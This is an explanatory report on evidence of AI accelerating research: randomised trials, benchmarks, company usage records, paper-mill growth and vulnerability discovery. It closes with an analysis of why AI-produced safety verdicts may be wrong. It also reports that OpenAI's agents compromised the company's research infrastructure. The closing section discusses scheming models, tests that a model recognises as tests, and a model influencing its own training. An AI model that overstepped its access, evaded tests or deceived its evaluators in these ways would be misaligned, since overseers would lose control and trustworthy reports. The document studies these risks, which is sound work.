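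Interpretability tools have so far helped agents little. In AuditBench they helped with the easier models, but the best results came from tools that examine only what a model writes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, also reports no clear gain for agents from current interpretability tools such as activation oracles, models trained to describe another model's internal activity in words. Better agents could gain more from these tools, since Sheshadri and colleagues found that an agent may fail to recognise useful evidence that a tool turns up.

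### What the experiments leave untested

Neither of Anthropic's studies tested whether the gains last. Companies often keep training a model with reinforcement learning to improve its skills, and this could undo an earlier fix for deception or sycophancy. Researchers could test for this by applying an agent's method, training the model further on unrelated tasks and repeating the audits. Chen and colleagues say they have not done this.

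Their approach also needs a benchmark, and some failures do not have one. A failure may be too new, or so rare that a test of a few hundred questions would miss it. If a model does something dangerous once in 100,000 conversations, a 200-question benchmark has about a 0.2% chance of catching it. Other failures may appear only after a model has worked on its own for days. An agent studying those could not try a new method every half hour, so alignment research would lose much of the speed that currently sets it apart from medicine. The researchers suggest training models to predict the next generation's failures, but they have not tested the idea.

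Agents have also not been tested on much of the research into systems whose outputs humans cannot judge. They have been tested on one part of it, weak-to-strong supervision, but in a version where the researchers have the right answers. None of these experiments asked agents to find out what a model knows but does not report, to design safeguards against a model that is trying to get around them, or to write a safety case for a highly capable system. Bowkis and colleagues argue that errors in such work could go undetected, so even an experiment might not show whether the agents had done it well.

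Neither study reports that Anthropic has used an agent's method to train a model it released. The agents have produced new results, and some held up on hidden tests, but no one has yet shown that these results make any model in public use safer.

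## Randomised trials and standard tests of AI in research work

Anthropic's comparison of its agents with 28 researchers was uneven because only the agents saw their scores. Randomised trials and standard tests allow cleaner comparisons. To estimate how much AI adds to people's work, a trial randomly assigns who uses it, or on which tasks. In a standard test, AI systems attempt tasks that experts have already solved, which measures what the systems can do without people.

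### METR's trial of software developers

The best-known trial is about programming, which takes up much of the time in AI research, including alignment. The testing organisation METR ran it with AI tools from February to June 2025, and Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen developers worked on large open-source projects to which they had contributed for five years on average. Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug, and predicted how long they would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether the developer could use AI for each task. The developers completed 246 tasks of about two hours each. When they could use AI, they mainly used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet in the code editor Cursor.

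Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after finishing they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Economists and machine-learning experts had predicted a cut of nearly 40%.

Other trials found gains. *Training for sustainable scientific software in the AI era*, a 2026 paper on teaching scientists to program, cites three randomised experiments in which 4,867 professional developers completed about 26% more tasks with an AI assistant. Less experienced developers gained more, which may explain part of the difference from METR's result, since METR's developers already knew their code very well. The trials also measured different outcomes. Becker and colleagues fixed the tasks in advance because other measures of output can rise when people merely split their work into smaller pieces.

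The 19% slowdown in METR's trial was measured with models that are long out of date, so it no longer describes current AI. But the developers also misjudged their own speed by about 40 percentage points, which still matters because so many later claims about AI rely on people's impressions of how much it helps them.

### Why METR could not simply repeat the trial

METR started a second experiment in August 2025. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) reported that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less. Both confidence intervals included a slowdown of up to 9%. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, reanalysed the data and estimated a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save a lot of time.

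METR considers its figures unreliable and probably too low. More developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand.

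Holding back tasks from a trial can hide even a very large effect. Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI cuts five of them to six minutes each but makes no difference to the rest, reducing the total from ten hours to five and a half. If the developer submits only the five tasks that AI doesn't speed up, the trial will show no effect. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant in the first trial admits to a milder version of this, keeping back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI.

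Agents also made time harder to measure. Some developers worked on something else while an agent was busy, so they could not easily say how long either job had taken. METR is considering shorter, better-paid experiments, as well as trials in which everyone does the same assigned tasks. It could also assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing, but then even fewer enthusiastic AI users would sign up.

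### Speed, value and a company's progress

People also change which tasks they do when AI makes some of them faster. METR (2026) therefore distinguishes the speed-up on the tasks people did before they had AI, the speed-up on the tasks they do now, and the increase in the value of their work. It expects the increase in value to fall between the two speed-ups. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive display of some data in one hour instead of 40. This is a fortyfold speed-up, but the research hardly benefits if the display is only slightly useful.

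Early in 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including researchers, academics and software engineers. The median respondent reported a threefold increase in speed but only a 1.4- to 2-fold increase in value, depending on how METR worded the question. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, gave lower estimates of value than any other group. METR also examined seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold increase on two or more questions. It could inspect the public work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

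METR (2026) also estimated time savings from the coding-session records of seven of its technical staff. It put the speed-up on tasks done with the agent Claude Code at 1.5 to 13 times, and treats these figures as a rough upper limit on the real gain.

METR's most recent measurement covers a whole company, Anthropic. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR examined the company's internal data from August to October 2026 and concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about 1.9 times as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3. METR attributes roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI, which implies that AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. In informal polls, some staff had estimated their own speed-up at as much as 12 times.

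This assessment comes closer than the developer trials to measuring progress in a field, but it has no control group, so METR had to judge how fast Anthropic would have moved without AI. Anthropic also removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. The assessment concerns capabilities, and alignment research at the company may have sped up by a different amount.

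### Trials in laboratories and clinics

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), the largest public trial at the laboratory bench, tested whether AI helps beginners do biology. The researchers were worried about misuse, since the skills needed to make a harmless virus for research overlap with those needed to make a dangerous one. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work through tasks that model how scientists build a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, while the other half could also use the best models then available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

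Four of the 77 people with AI completed the central series of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. So few people finished that the trial cannot rule out a moderate effect in either direction. Other results suggest a small benefit. In the AI group, 69% of people succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% in the other group, and they did so about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. But the models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials, and both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. AI users lost some confidence in AI during the trial, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

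Beginners gained more on biology problems they could solve at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The two studies used different tasks, so the comparison is loose, but it fits the theory that physical work limits what AI can add. Newer models may give better laboratory advice, but only a new trial could show how much of it beginners can carry out.

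*The effectiveness of large language models in medical AI research for physicians* (2025) describes a trial in which 64 junior eye doctors had two weeks to build a system that recognises cataracts. Of those with ChatGPT-3.5, a model that is now primitive, 87.5% completed the project, compared with 25% of those without it. The doctors understood cataracts but had little technical training, and AI supplied the skill they lacked. Two weeks later, 41% of the successful AI users completed a new project without a language model, so some had learned and others still depended on the tool.

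People using AI can also finish more work while understanding it less. *Training for sustainable scientific software in the AI era* cites an experiment in which 69 students, researchers and developers programmed both with and without AI. Their median task completion more than doubled with AI, but their median score on questions about the resulting code fell from 100% to 87.5%. That loss of understanding would be serious in the analysis of a drug trial, though minor in a throwaway script.

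The largest of these trials tested whether AI comments could prompt scientists to revise their papers. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale*, randomly chose half of 31,020 recent preprints, papers posted online before formal publication, and in 2024 emailed their authors AI-written comments. Over the next month, these authors posted 12.55% more revised versions than those who received no email. Revisions were rare, so this was only about one extra revision for every 200 papers. A simple reminder without AI comments might have had some of the same effect, and the revisions may not have made the papers more accurate.

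People in a trial of AI always know whether they are using it, whereas drug trials can hide from patients which treatment they are getting. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that access to AI may itself make people more motivated, which would make the tool look more useful than it is. None of these trials tested alignment researchers, so the programming experiments are the closest evidence for that field.

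### Fifty problems in theoretical physics

Standard tests avoid the difficulty of finding people willing to work without AI. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished research problems collected from specialists in different areas of physics, each with an answer that is easy to check but hard to guess. A leading expert could typically solve one in about a day, though experts in neighbouring specialities would need much longer. One problem requires adapting a published paper's five-dimensional calculation to four-dimensional spacetime, which took one of the paper's authors about a day. Two of the weaker AI systems copied the five-dimensional formulas unchanged.

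OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with access to the web and programming tools, got 49 of the 50 final answers right, for under $3 each on average. Claude Opus 5.5 got 46, and the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash got 27. Astra still got 46 without the web, which suggests that it had memorised much of the physics literature. As recently as February 2025, *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* (2025) reported that the best models of the time could not solve most of its research-level problems.

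Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong. When the specialists rechecked, they found subtle errors in their own solutions, and the corrected versions agreed with Astra's. This is strong evidence of Astra's skill, but it also suggests a problem for future tests, because once a model makes fewer mistakes than the people who write the answers, its score depends partly on their mistakes.

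The problems mostly involve extending a known result with known techniques. In real research, physicists first have to build a theory, ask a good question about it and turn that question into a calculation. In Chandra and colleagues' experience, agents are poor at choosing interesting problems and at switching to an easier but still worthwhile one when the first proves too hard. As of October 2026, agents working alone had not produced a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics.

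### Repeating analyses and finding patients

In another test, CORE-Bench, agents repeat published scientific work. An agent receives a paper's code and data, has to get the code running, and then answers questions about the results. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, corrected the hardest version after finding errors in 15 of its tasks and shortcuts in 20. The new version has 39 tasks: 16 from medicine, 13 from computer science and 10 from the social sciences. Claude Opus 4.6 solved all of them, and GPT-5.4 reached 97%.

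The software that connects a model to its tools made a large difference. At the same setting, GPT-5.4 solved 95% of the tasks with OpenAI's own coding software but only 51% with the software in which Opus 4.6 got its perfect score. The agents were poor judges of their own work. Across repeated runs, OpenAI's models succeeded 93% of the time but reported an average confidence of only 32%, and their confidence did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so a scientist would still have to check everything.

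Nadgir and colleagues also ran a small randomised trial in which people tried to reproduce results from 20 papers in machine learning and social science. Working with an AI agent more than halved the time this took. The real saving was probably larger, because a fifth of the sessions without AI reached the three-hour limit before the person finished. Repeating an analysis can expose a broken program or a misreported number, but it will also repeat any flaws in the original experiment's design.

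Extending machine-learning research is harder. OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents succeeded on their own at 35% of the company's research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, where the question had no score, reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers.

Finding patients who qualify for a clinical trial is one of the slow steps in drug development. *Translating evidence into practice* reports a test by a different team, in which TrialGPT, a system built on language models, and human staff screened the same 55 patients. Of the 11 who were eligible, TrialGPT found nine and the staff found four. TrialGPT wrongly accepted three of the 44 ineligible patients, and the staff wrongly accepted one. Eleven eligible patients are too few for a precise estimate, but if the result held up elsewhere, trials could fill their places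 faster. The follow-up would still take as long as before.

### How the fields compare

The table also includes FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems with checkable answers. Its score comes from OpenAI. The last row shows results for people working with AI, because no AI agent did the lab work in that trial.

| Work | AI system | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems (FrontierMath Tier 4) | GPT-6 Astra | 98% |
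| Theoretical physics problems (TheoPhysEval) | GPT-6 Astra | 98% |
| Repeating published analyses, 16 of 39 in medicine (CORE-Bench v1.1) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% |
| Finding patients eligible for a clinical trial | TrialGPT | 82%; staff found 36% |
| AI research tasks that take a person four to eight hours | OpenAI's agents, October 2026 | 35% |
| Central laboratory tasks in building a virus | Beginners with mid-2025 models | 5%; 7% without AI |

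The highest and lowest results in the table fit the order that theory predicts. AI did best where answers were easy to check and added least where people had to work with their hands. But computer science did not score higher than medicine. Opus 4.6 handled medical data as well as any other kind, so the work with cells and patients, which CORE-Bench leaves out, probably holds medicine back.

The scores in the table may depend partly on how the tasks were chosen, so they are not a reliable ranking of fields. AI research comes near the bottom even though companies put enormous effort into automating it, probably because OpenAI counted tasks from its real work, including awkward ones that no test designer would choose. The high scores come from questions selected because they had definite answers. Chandra and colleagues found such questions easy to write for quantum field theory and harder for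 some other parts of physics. A test of alignment research built the same way would leave out the field's conceptual side.

Physics and mathematics have the same score but very different records of discovery. One likely reason is that mathematicians had already stated their most famous problems precisely, so agents could start on them immediately, whereas much of the difficulty in physics is finding the right question. If so, the conceptual part of alignment research is closer to physics.

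Longer trials could capture more of this than trials of an afternoon's programming. *Evaluating an AI-Powered Research Development Tool for Academic Productivity and Well-being* (2026), a planned trial mainly for doctoral students and junior female economists, will run until June 2028. But a trial that assigns AI to individual researchers can miss its effect on their field. If the researchers with AI discover a better method and publish it, those without AI will use it too. The whole field would move faster, but the two groups might look much the same.

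## Records of AI use in laboratories, journals and security work

Records from companies, journals and security teams show how people use AI outside experiments. They cover whole organisations and millions of papers, far more than most trials can. But people weren't randomly assigned to use AI, so anyone reading the figures has to work out what else changed at the same time.

### Agents at OpenAI

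OpenAI published some of the most detailed company figures in September 2026, when it announced its research intern. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked.

An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so agents ran for 24.8 hours per person per day. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that this includes agents started by other agents, and that many run at the same time. Hours count whether or not they produce a result.

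The median researcher at OpenAI used more than $600 worth of AI a day at customer prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, that is more than $150,000 and $1.75 million a year, respectively. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

Epoch AI created its taxonomy of AI research because forecasters tend to extrapolate whatever is easiest to measure. Under that taxonomy, code for research and infrastructure made up the largest part of what OpenAI's agents produced in January. By August, technical help and the monitoring of training runs had also grown notably.

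The minimal share of output that went to high-level planning is weak evidence about who makes the decisions, because OpenAI measured output in tokens. A decision to drop a project fits in one sentence, while carrying out a project can take thousands of lines of code, so planning would be a small share of tokens even if agents did a lot of it. Better evidence is that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but an AI classifier judged success, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

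Some of the most convincing evidence is less direct. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. The number of posts in a main technical support channel also fell, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over the questions. Agents seem to have removed an obstacle, though the figures do not measure how much it had been slowing research.

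### Code, output and progress at Anthropic

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase in May 2026, compared with a few per cent before February 2025. In March, the company also asked 130 research staff how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public, than they would have without AI. The table shows these figures alongside METR's later estimate of the company's progress.

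| Measure | Increase | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Code added per engineer per day, second quarter of 2026 | 8 times | 2024 |
| Output, median estimate by staff, March 2026 | About 4 times | Working without AI |
| Progress on well-defined tasks, August to October 2026 | 1.9 times, or about 1.7 times from AI alone | March 2024 to October 2025 |

The estimates use different baselines, and METR's includes months when staff already had some AI help, which lowers its figure. Even so, the estimate that comes closest to measuring actual progress is the smallest, although it covers the most recent period. Anthropic itself says the eightfold rise in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

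Some of the extra work is also worth less than the time it would once have taken. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one kind of error a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic gives this as an example of work that nobody would otherwise have done, so although the fixes were useful, the company did not gain four years of research.

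Anthropic also tested Claude's judgement on records of real research sessions. It found 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude only what had happened up to then, and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared Claude's suggestion with the researcher's choice. It judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier.

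At another 127 moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time. If both rates held generally, Claude would do better than researchers on most decisions only if the researchers chose badly on over two thirds of them.

### Why activity can grow faster than progress

Growth in computing power could instead explain OpenAI's record number of experiments. Epoch AI estimates that the company's total computing power quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, when about half of it went to research and development. Spending on computing has since grown about threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026).

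Better models also come partly from more computing power. In a July note on measuring AI research, METR (2026) explains that crediting AI with part of a company's progress first requires estimating how much came from human researchers and how much from computing power. The measurement also always comes late, because an improvement can be measured only once a model has it.

Companies also choose what to report, and METR warns that accounts of AI's contributions are biased towards successes. OpenAI has a commercial interest in its figures, and it repeated the 3.1 agent-workdays figure in an essay about what businesses can gain from more capable AI. The figure may still be right, and both companies volunteered important caveats, but outsiders cannot see the measurements that the companies left out.

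Finally, people's work shifts to whatever AI cannot yet do. Suppose a researcher used to run one experiment a day and had time to study two. With agents, the researcher can run ten but still study only two, so understanding at most doubles. The same slow-step problem limits drug development. At Anthropic, human review of code already became a bottleneck as Claude wrote more of it, and staff now have far more ideas than they can pursue.

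### How much of the work goes to safety

The most useful figure for comparing fields would be the share of agents' work that goes to alignment and other safety research. OpenAI does not report this share, whether measured by agent time, experiments or computing power. Epoch AI's six phases do not separate safety research from other research, since an experiment on deception and one on programming skill both count as "run". Counting a company's safety papers would be a poor substitute, because companies publish some kinds of research much more readily than others.

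OpenAI reports that it tightened its safety rules after discovering on 20 July 2026 that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down part of its training system and brought it back with restrictions. Until 6 August, most of the computing power for reinforcement learning experiments on Astra-class models went to testing safety and security improvements. This is a rare record of how much computing power goes to safety, but it covers only one class of models for less than three weeks after an emergency.

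On 7 August, OpenAI restricted Astra further because early evidence suggested that it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the next week, in the workloads OpenAI analysed, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the amount for other models rose by 17.2%. This increase offset about 85% of the fall, so the total dropped by only around 2%. Researchers had mostly put the machines to other uses, so a rule that slows work on one model does not by itself move resources to safety.

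There is also little information about how safety researchers use AI. In an earlier Anthropic survey of 132 of its engineers and researchers, alignment and safety staff reported using Claude to visualize their data, among other things. METR used a data visualization as its example of a task that AI makes hugely faster but that may have little value.

### AI and the output of scientists

Scientific papers provide records of AI use that companies do not control. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, studied 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024. They trained software to recognise abstracts that a language model had probably helped to write, then compared authors' output before and after their first such abstract with the output of similar authors who had none. Authors with such an abstract increased their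 output by 36.2% on arXiv, which covers mainly mathematics, physics and computer science, by 52.9% on the biology site bioRxiv, and by 59.8% on the social science site SSRN.

By this measure, biology gained more than mathematics and computer science, though theory suggests those two fields should see larger gains in results. This is probably because AI helped with writing. Authors with Asian names at Asian institutions gained the most, up to 89.3% on bioRxiv, while authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries gained between 23.7% and 46.2%.

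Kusumegi and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the increase. They count an author as an adopter from the month of the author's first abstract suspected of AI use, so adoption always falls in a month when the author finished a paper, and authors who write more papers have more chances to be flagged. The data also end before the first reasoning models were released.

Having more papers does not necessarily mean having better ones. Among papers with no sign of AI use, those with more complex language were more likely to appear in a peer-reviewed journal or conference, but among papers written with AI, they were less likely to. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a leading machine-learning conference followed the same pattern. Reviewers now have more papers to read and can no longer rely on polished writing as a rough sign of careful work.

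### Whether AI narrows research

Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, searched 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in six natural sciences, including biology and medicine, and found about 311,000 that used AI methods. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not and received 4.84 times as many citations. This may be because able or well-funded scientists adopt AI sooner, although the advantage remained when Hao and colleagues compared people with similar early careers.

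As a group, the AI papers covered a narrower range of topics. Hao and colleagues mapped papers so that similar ones lay close together, then measured how far a sample spread out. AI papers spread 4.63% less than others, and scientists engaged with one another's work 22% less. AI research clustered in areas with plentiful data. Drug discovery fits this pattern, since most of its AI work goes into molecules for known targets.

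*Does artificial intelligence advance science?* (2026) finds that AI research tends to be more novel and to receive more citations, depending on how scientists adopt AI. Novelty is high where they adapt it creatively to their own field. This is compatible with the finding that AI papers together cover fewer areas, because each paper may still contain something new.

Most of the research in Hao and colleagues' data used older machine learning, so it provides little evidence about language models. In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for changes after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. They analysed the full text of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025 in computer science, mathematics, physics, and the health and life sciences. Some words, such as "underscore", became much more common, but most other trends continued as before.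 Topics in mathematics and physics stayed just as varied, while those in computer science had been converging since long before 2022.

Two changes in health and life sciences papers after 2022 could be mistaken for effects of AI. Papers seemed to become more alike, but most of this effect disappeared when Bekkerman and colleagues removed 105 stock phrases, such as those in licences and lists of authors' contributions. Biomedical output also jumped in 2023, especially in Asia, which they attributed mainly to recovery from COVID-19 disruption.

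Individual biologists who adopted AI wrote 50% more papers, but the field shows no clear effect, possibly because too few biologists adopted it. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2025) uses changes in vocabulary across more than 15 million abstracts to estimate that language models had processed at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts in 2024, and up to 40% in some groups. If 13.5% of authors each wrote 50% more papers, the field's output would rise by about 7%, which the swings of the pandemic years could easily hide.

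### Mass-produced papers on health data

In *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity*, Spick, Onoja and colleagues (2026) counted papers that used any of 36 health databases and compared the counts with a projection of the 2014 to 2022 trend. For nine databases, the number of papers far exceeded the projection. Together these nine accounted for 23,005 papers in 2025, three times as many as in 2022 and 11,577 more than projected. Papers on genomics, which served as a comparison, increased by a factor of only 1.4.

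The titles had also become more alike. Among papers using CDC WONDER, a collection of American public health data, the share with "trends" in the title rose from about 20% in 2022 to 69% in 2025. Spick and colleagues suspect that the cause is paper mills, businesses that mass-produce manuscripts for sale, using AI. Their evidence is circumstantial, because they relied on timing and wording and did not test individual papers for AI use.

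Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025), in *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, examined papers based on NHANES, an American health survey. Many linked a single factor to a single disease without correcting for the number of links that researchers could have tried. A large survey contains thousands of such pairs, so chance alone will produce many apparent links. Ide and Nakayama (2026), in *Epidemiological Alchemy in the AI Era Comes Under Close Scrutiny*, note that these formulaic papers rose from four a year to 190 in just over nine months of 2024. Two major publishers, PLOS and Frontiers, have stopped considering studies based on NHANES alone.

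These papers add to any count of medical research, but many probably make the field worse. The number of papers using the FDA's database of drug side effects increased 5.6-fold between 2022 and 2025, so a doctor looking for a real danger among them has much more to read.

### Finding and fixing software flaws

Software security allows a closer comparison of activity with outcomes, because public lists track both the flaws people find and the ones attackers use. The technology site Clubic reported in November that more than 100,000 flaws had been recorded so far in 2026. The security company Trend Micro put the total for all of 2025 at 48,185. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) describes a mid-year forecast of about 66,000 for 2026, which turned out to be far too low. The forecasters attributed the rise to AI-assisted discovery and to changes in how people report flaws.

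Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began in April, gives software companies and open-source groups access to Mythos Preview so they can find flaws in their own code. Anthropic also searches open-source software itself and reports flaws to the people who maintain each program. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals.

| Stage, as of 2 November 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude models found | 37,966 |
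| Findings that outside security firms reviewed | 6,376 |
| Findings that those firms confirmed | 6,009 |
| Flaws that maintainers received a report about | 5,087 |
| Reports that maintainers acknowledged | 3,635 |
| Flaws that maintainers patched | 629 |

Claude finds possible flaws much faster than people can confirm them, and maintainers have so far patched about one in eight of those reported. The numbers don't form a simple sequence, because 3,225 of the 5,087 reports went to maintainers without the outside firms' check.

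VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a harsher account. VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, counted the entries in Anthropic's public ledger, a separate list of individual findings. On the same date, the ledger marked only 217 flaws as fixed, 15 more than in September. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) adds that the ledger listed 4,866 others as reported to maintainers, 1,654 as duplicates and 419 as withdrawn by Anthropic.

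The two sets of figures conflict on whether fixing has stalled. In September, VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity reported in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) that Anthropic's totals showed 421 patched flaws, while the ledger showed 202. By November, the totals had risen by 208 and the ledger by 15. Delays in updating the ledger may explain part of the gap. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) compared VulnCheck's analysis with Anthropic's data and concluded that some of the criticism holds but some rests on a reading that the data do not support.

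Many maintainers have also had little time to fix the flaws. By the ledger's figures, more than half the reports were added after early September, and finders usually keep a flaw private for 90 days to allow time for a fix. Anthropic calls the number of patches a more reliable measure than the number of confirmed flaws, but a slow one.

The quality of the reports is also in dispute. The outside firms confirmed 94.2% of what they reviewed, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that this figure includes duplicates and real bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, analysed 34 of the 45 reports he received and found that 19 were not vulnerabilities. Maintainers of other programs also judged the flaws less serious than Claude did. Among the flaws both had rated, Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5% as critical or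 high in severity, while maintainers gave only 51.3% those ratings.

Companies that repair their own software have done much better. Engadget's *Anthropic says Mythos has already found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities* reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox. Anthropic says one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual. Anthropic's ledger omits fixes like these, so it understates what the project has achieved. A company can assign paid engineers to repairs, while an open-source program may depend on a few volunteers. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026) reported as early as May that maintainers had become a major bottleneck.

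The goal of security work is fewer successful attacks. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) found evidence that attackers had begun using 495 flaws in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4% of the number published in that period, down from 1.9% a year earlier. If about half of 2025's flaws were published in the first half of that year, attackers began using roughly 460 then. On that estimate, the number of published flaws rose by almost half, while the number attackers began using rose by less than a tenth.

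Attackers exploited flaws found with AI about as often as other flaws. Of 1,061 flaws found with AI, VulnCheck (2026) counted 14 that had been exploited. This low rate could mean that most of the flaws were unimportant, or that maintainers patched them before attackers could use them. To tell which, researchers would need to know how many of the patched flaws attackers would otherwise have found, and how soon.

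## Whether safety findings produced by AI can be trusted

A security team can check a reported software flaw by trying to exploit it, but researchers have no equally direct and safe way to check a finding that a very capable AI model is safe. As AI agents do more of the research behind such findings, companies may have to decide whether to release a model based on work that no person has fully checked. Bowkis and colleagues argue that a company could then release a dangerous model in good faith, even if its agents were not trying to mislead anyone.

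### How a wrong verdict could survive review

One plan is to use each generation of AI to help establish that the next one is safe. People and many copies of the current model study its successor and estimate the probability that it is not scheming, meaning pursuing a hidden objective. If the overall safety assessment is reassuring enough, the company puts the successor to work, including on assessing the model after it.

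Researchers might fail to find any way to align the next model, but then they would know it and could stop. The argument is about researchers who have failed and think they have succeeded. It has four premises:

1. Researchers cannot directly measure whether a sufficiently advanced model is aligned. They have to use proxies, such as honesty tests.
2. Judging how much a proxy reveals, and combining many results into one estimate, are hard-to-supervise tasks. AI trained on people's judgements will repeat people's mistakes.
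3. Reviewers will find these mistakes harder to catch when AI has done the research.
4. A company may act on a wrong assessment before anyone corrects it.

Different proxies for safety can give conflicting results. In Anthropic's August study, the best method against deception did much better on the benchmarks than in an audit. Somebody has to judge which of the two better predicts what the model would do outside a test, because neither result shows this.

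For now, people make most of these judgements. They set the targets, decide whether a result would hold in other settings and combine the evidence. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to take over more of this work, until people are like a funding body reading reports from its projects. Agents would also begin to invent the measures that other agents try to score well on. A flaw in one of those measures would affect every study that used it.

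### Five tests with a shared blind spot

Evidence is hard to combine when several studies can be wrong for the same reason. Suppose five safety tests each miss a certain flaw 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five miss it is

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.00032

or about 0.03%. Now suppose there is also a 10% chance that the tests share a blind spot that defeats them all, for instance because the model recognises each of them as a test. The chance that all five miss the flaw becomes

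0.1 + 0.9 × 0.00032 ≈ 0.1003

or about 10%, which is more than 300 times higher.

The last row of the table assumes that before the test, researchers thought there was a 20% chance that the model had the flaw, and that a model without the flaw always passes.

| | Independent tests | 10% chance of a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that five tests all miss the flaw | 0.03% | 10% |
| Chance that ten tests all miss it | 0.00001% | 10% |
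| Chance that a model is flawed after passing five tests | 0.008% | 2.4% |

Adding five more tests of the same kind barely reduces the risk if they share the blind spot, whereas halving the chance of a blind spot roughly halves the risk. Researchers would not discover a shared blind spot by measuring each test separately. If the chance of a blind spot were 10%, and each test missed the flaw 11% of the time without one, each test's overall miss rate would be about 20%, but all five would fail together about 10% of the time.

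Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that each provide evidence that a new model is not scheming, but all assume the same theory of how models acquire their character. If the theory is wrong, the ten papers may together provide little more evidence than one. Studies can also be wrong together because the same AI did the research or reviewers share a bias. The links between studies can also change suddenly. If a new model learned to influence its own training, every paper that had ruled this out would become unreliable at once.

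Safety engineers have methods for mapping such links, but they can map only the links they know about. A company could reduce the number of links by basing its assessment on a few key studies, but it would then have to trust whoever chose them. If agents had produced thousands of papers, another agent would probably make that choice.

### Why AI's mistakes may be harder to catch

Human research has undetected mistakes too, so the argument needs some reason to expect worse from AI. Bowkis and colleagues give five:

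- Training rewards research that human judges approve of. It removes the mistakes that judges notice and leaves the ones they miss.
- Agents make mistakes that would not occur to a person. An agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which gives the test away to the model taking it.
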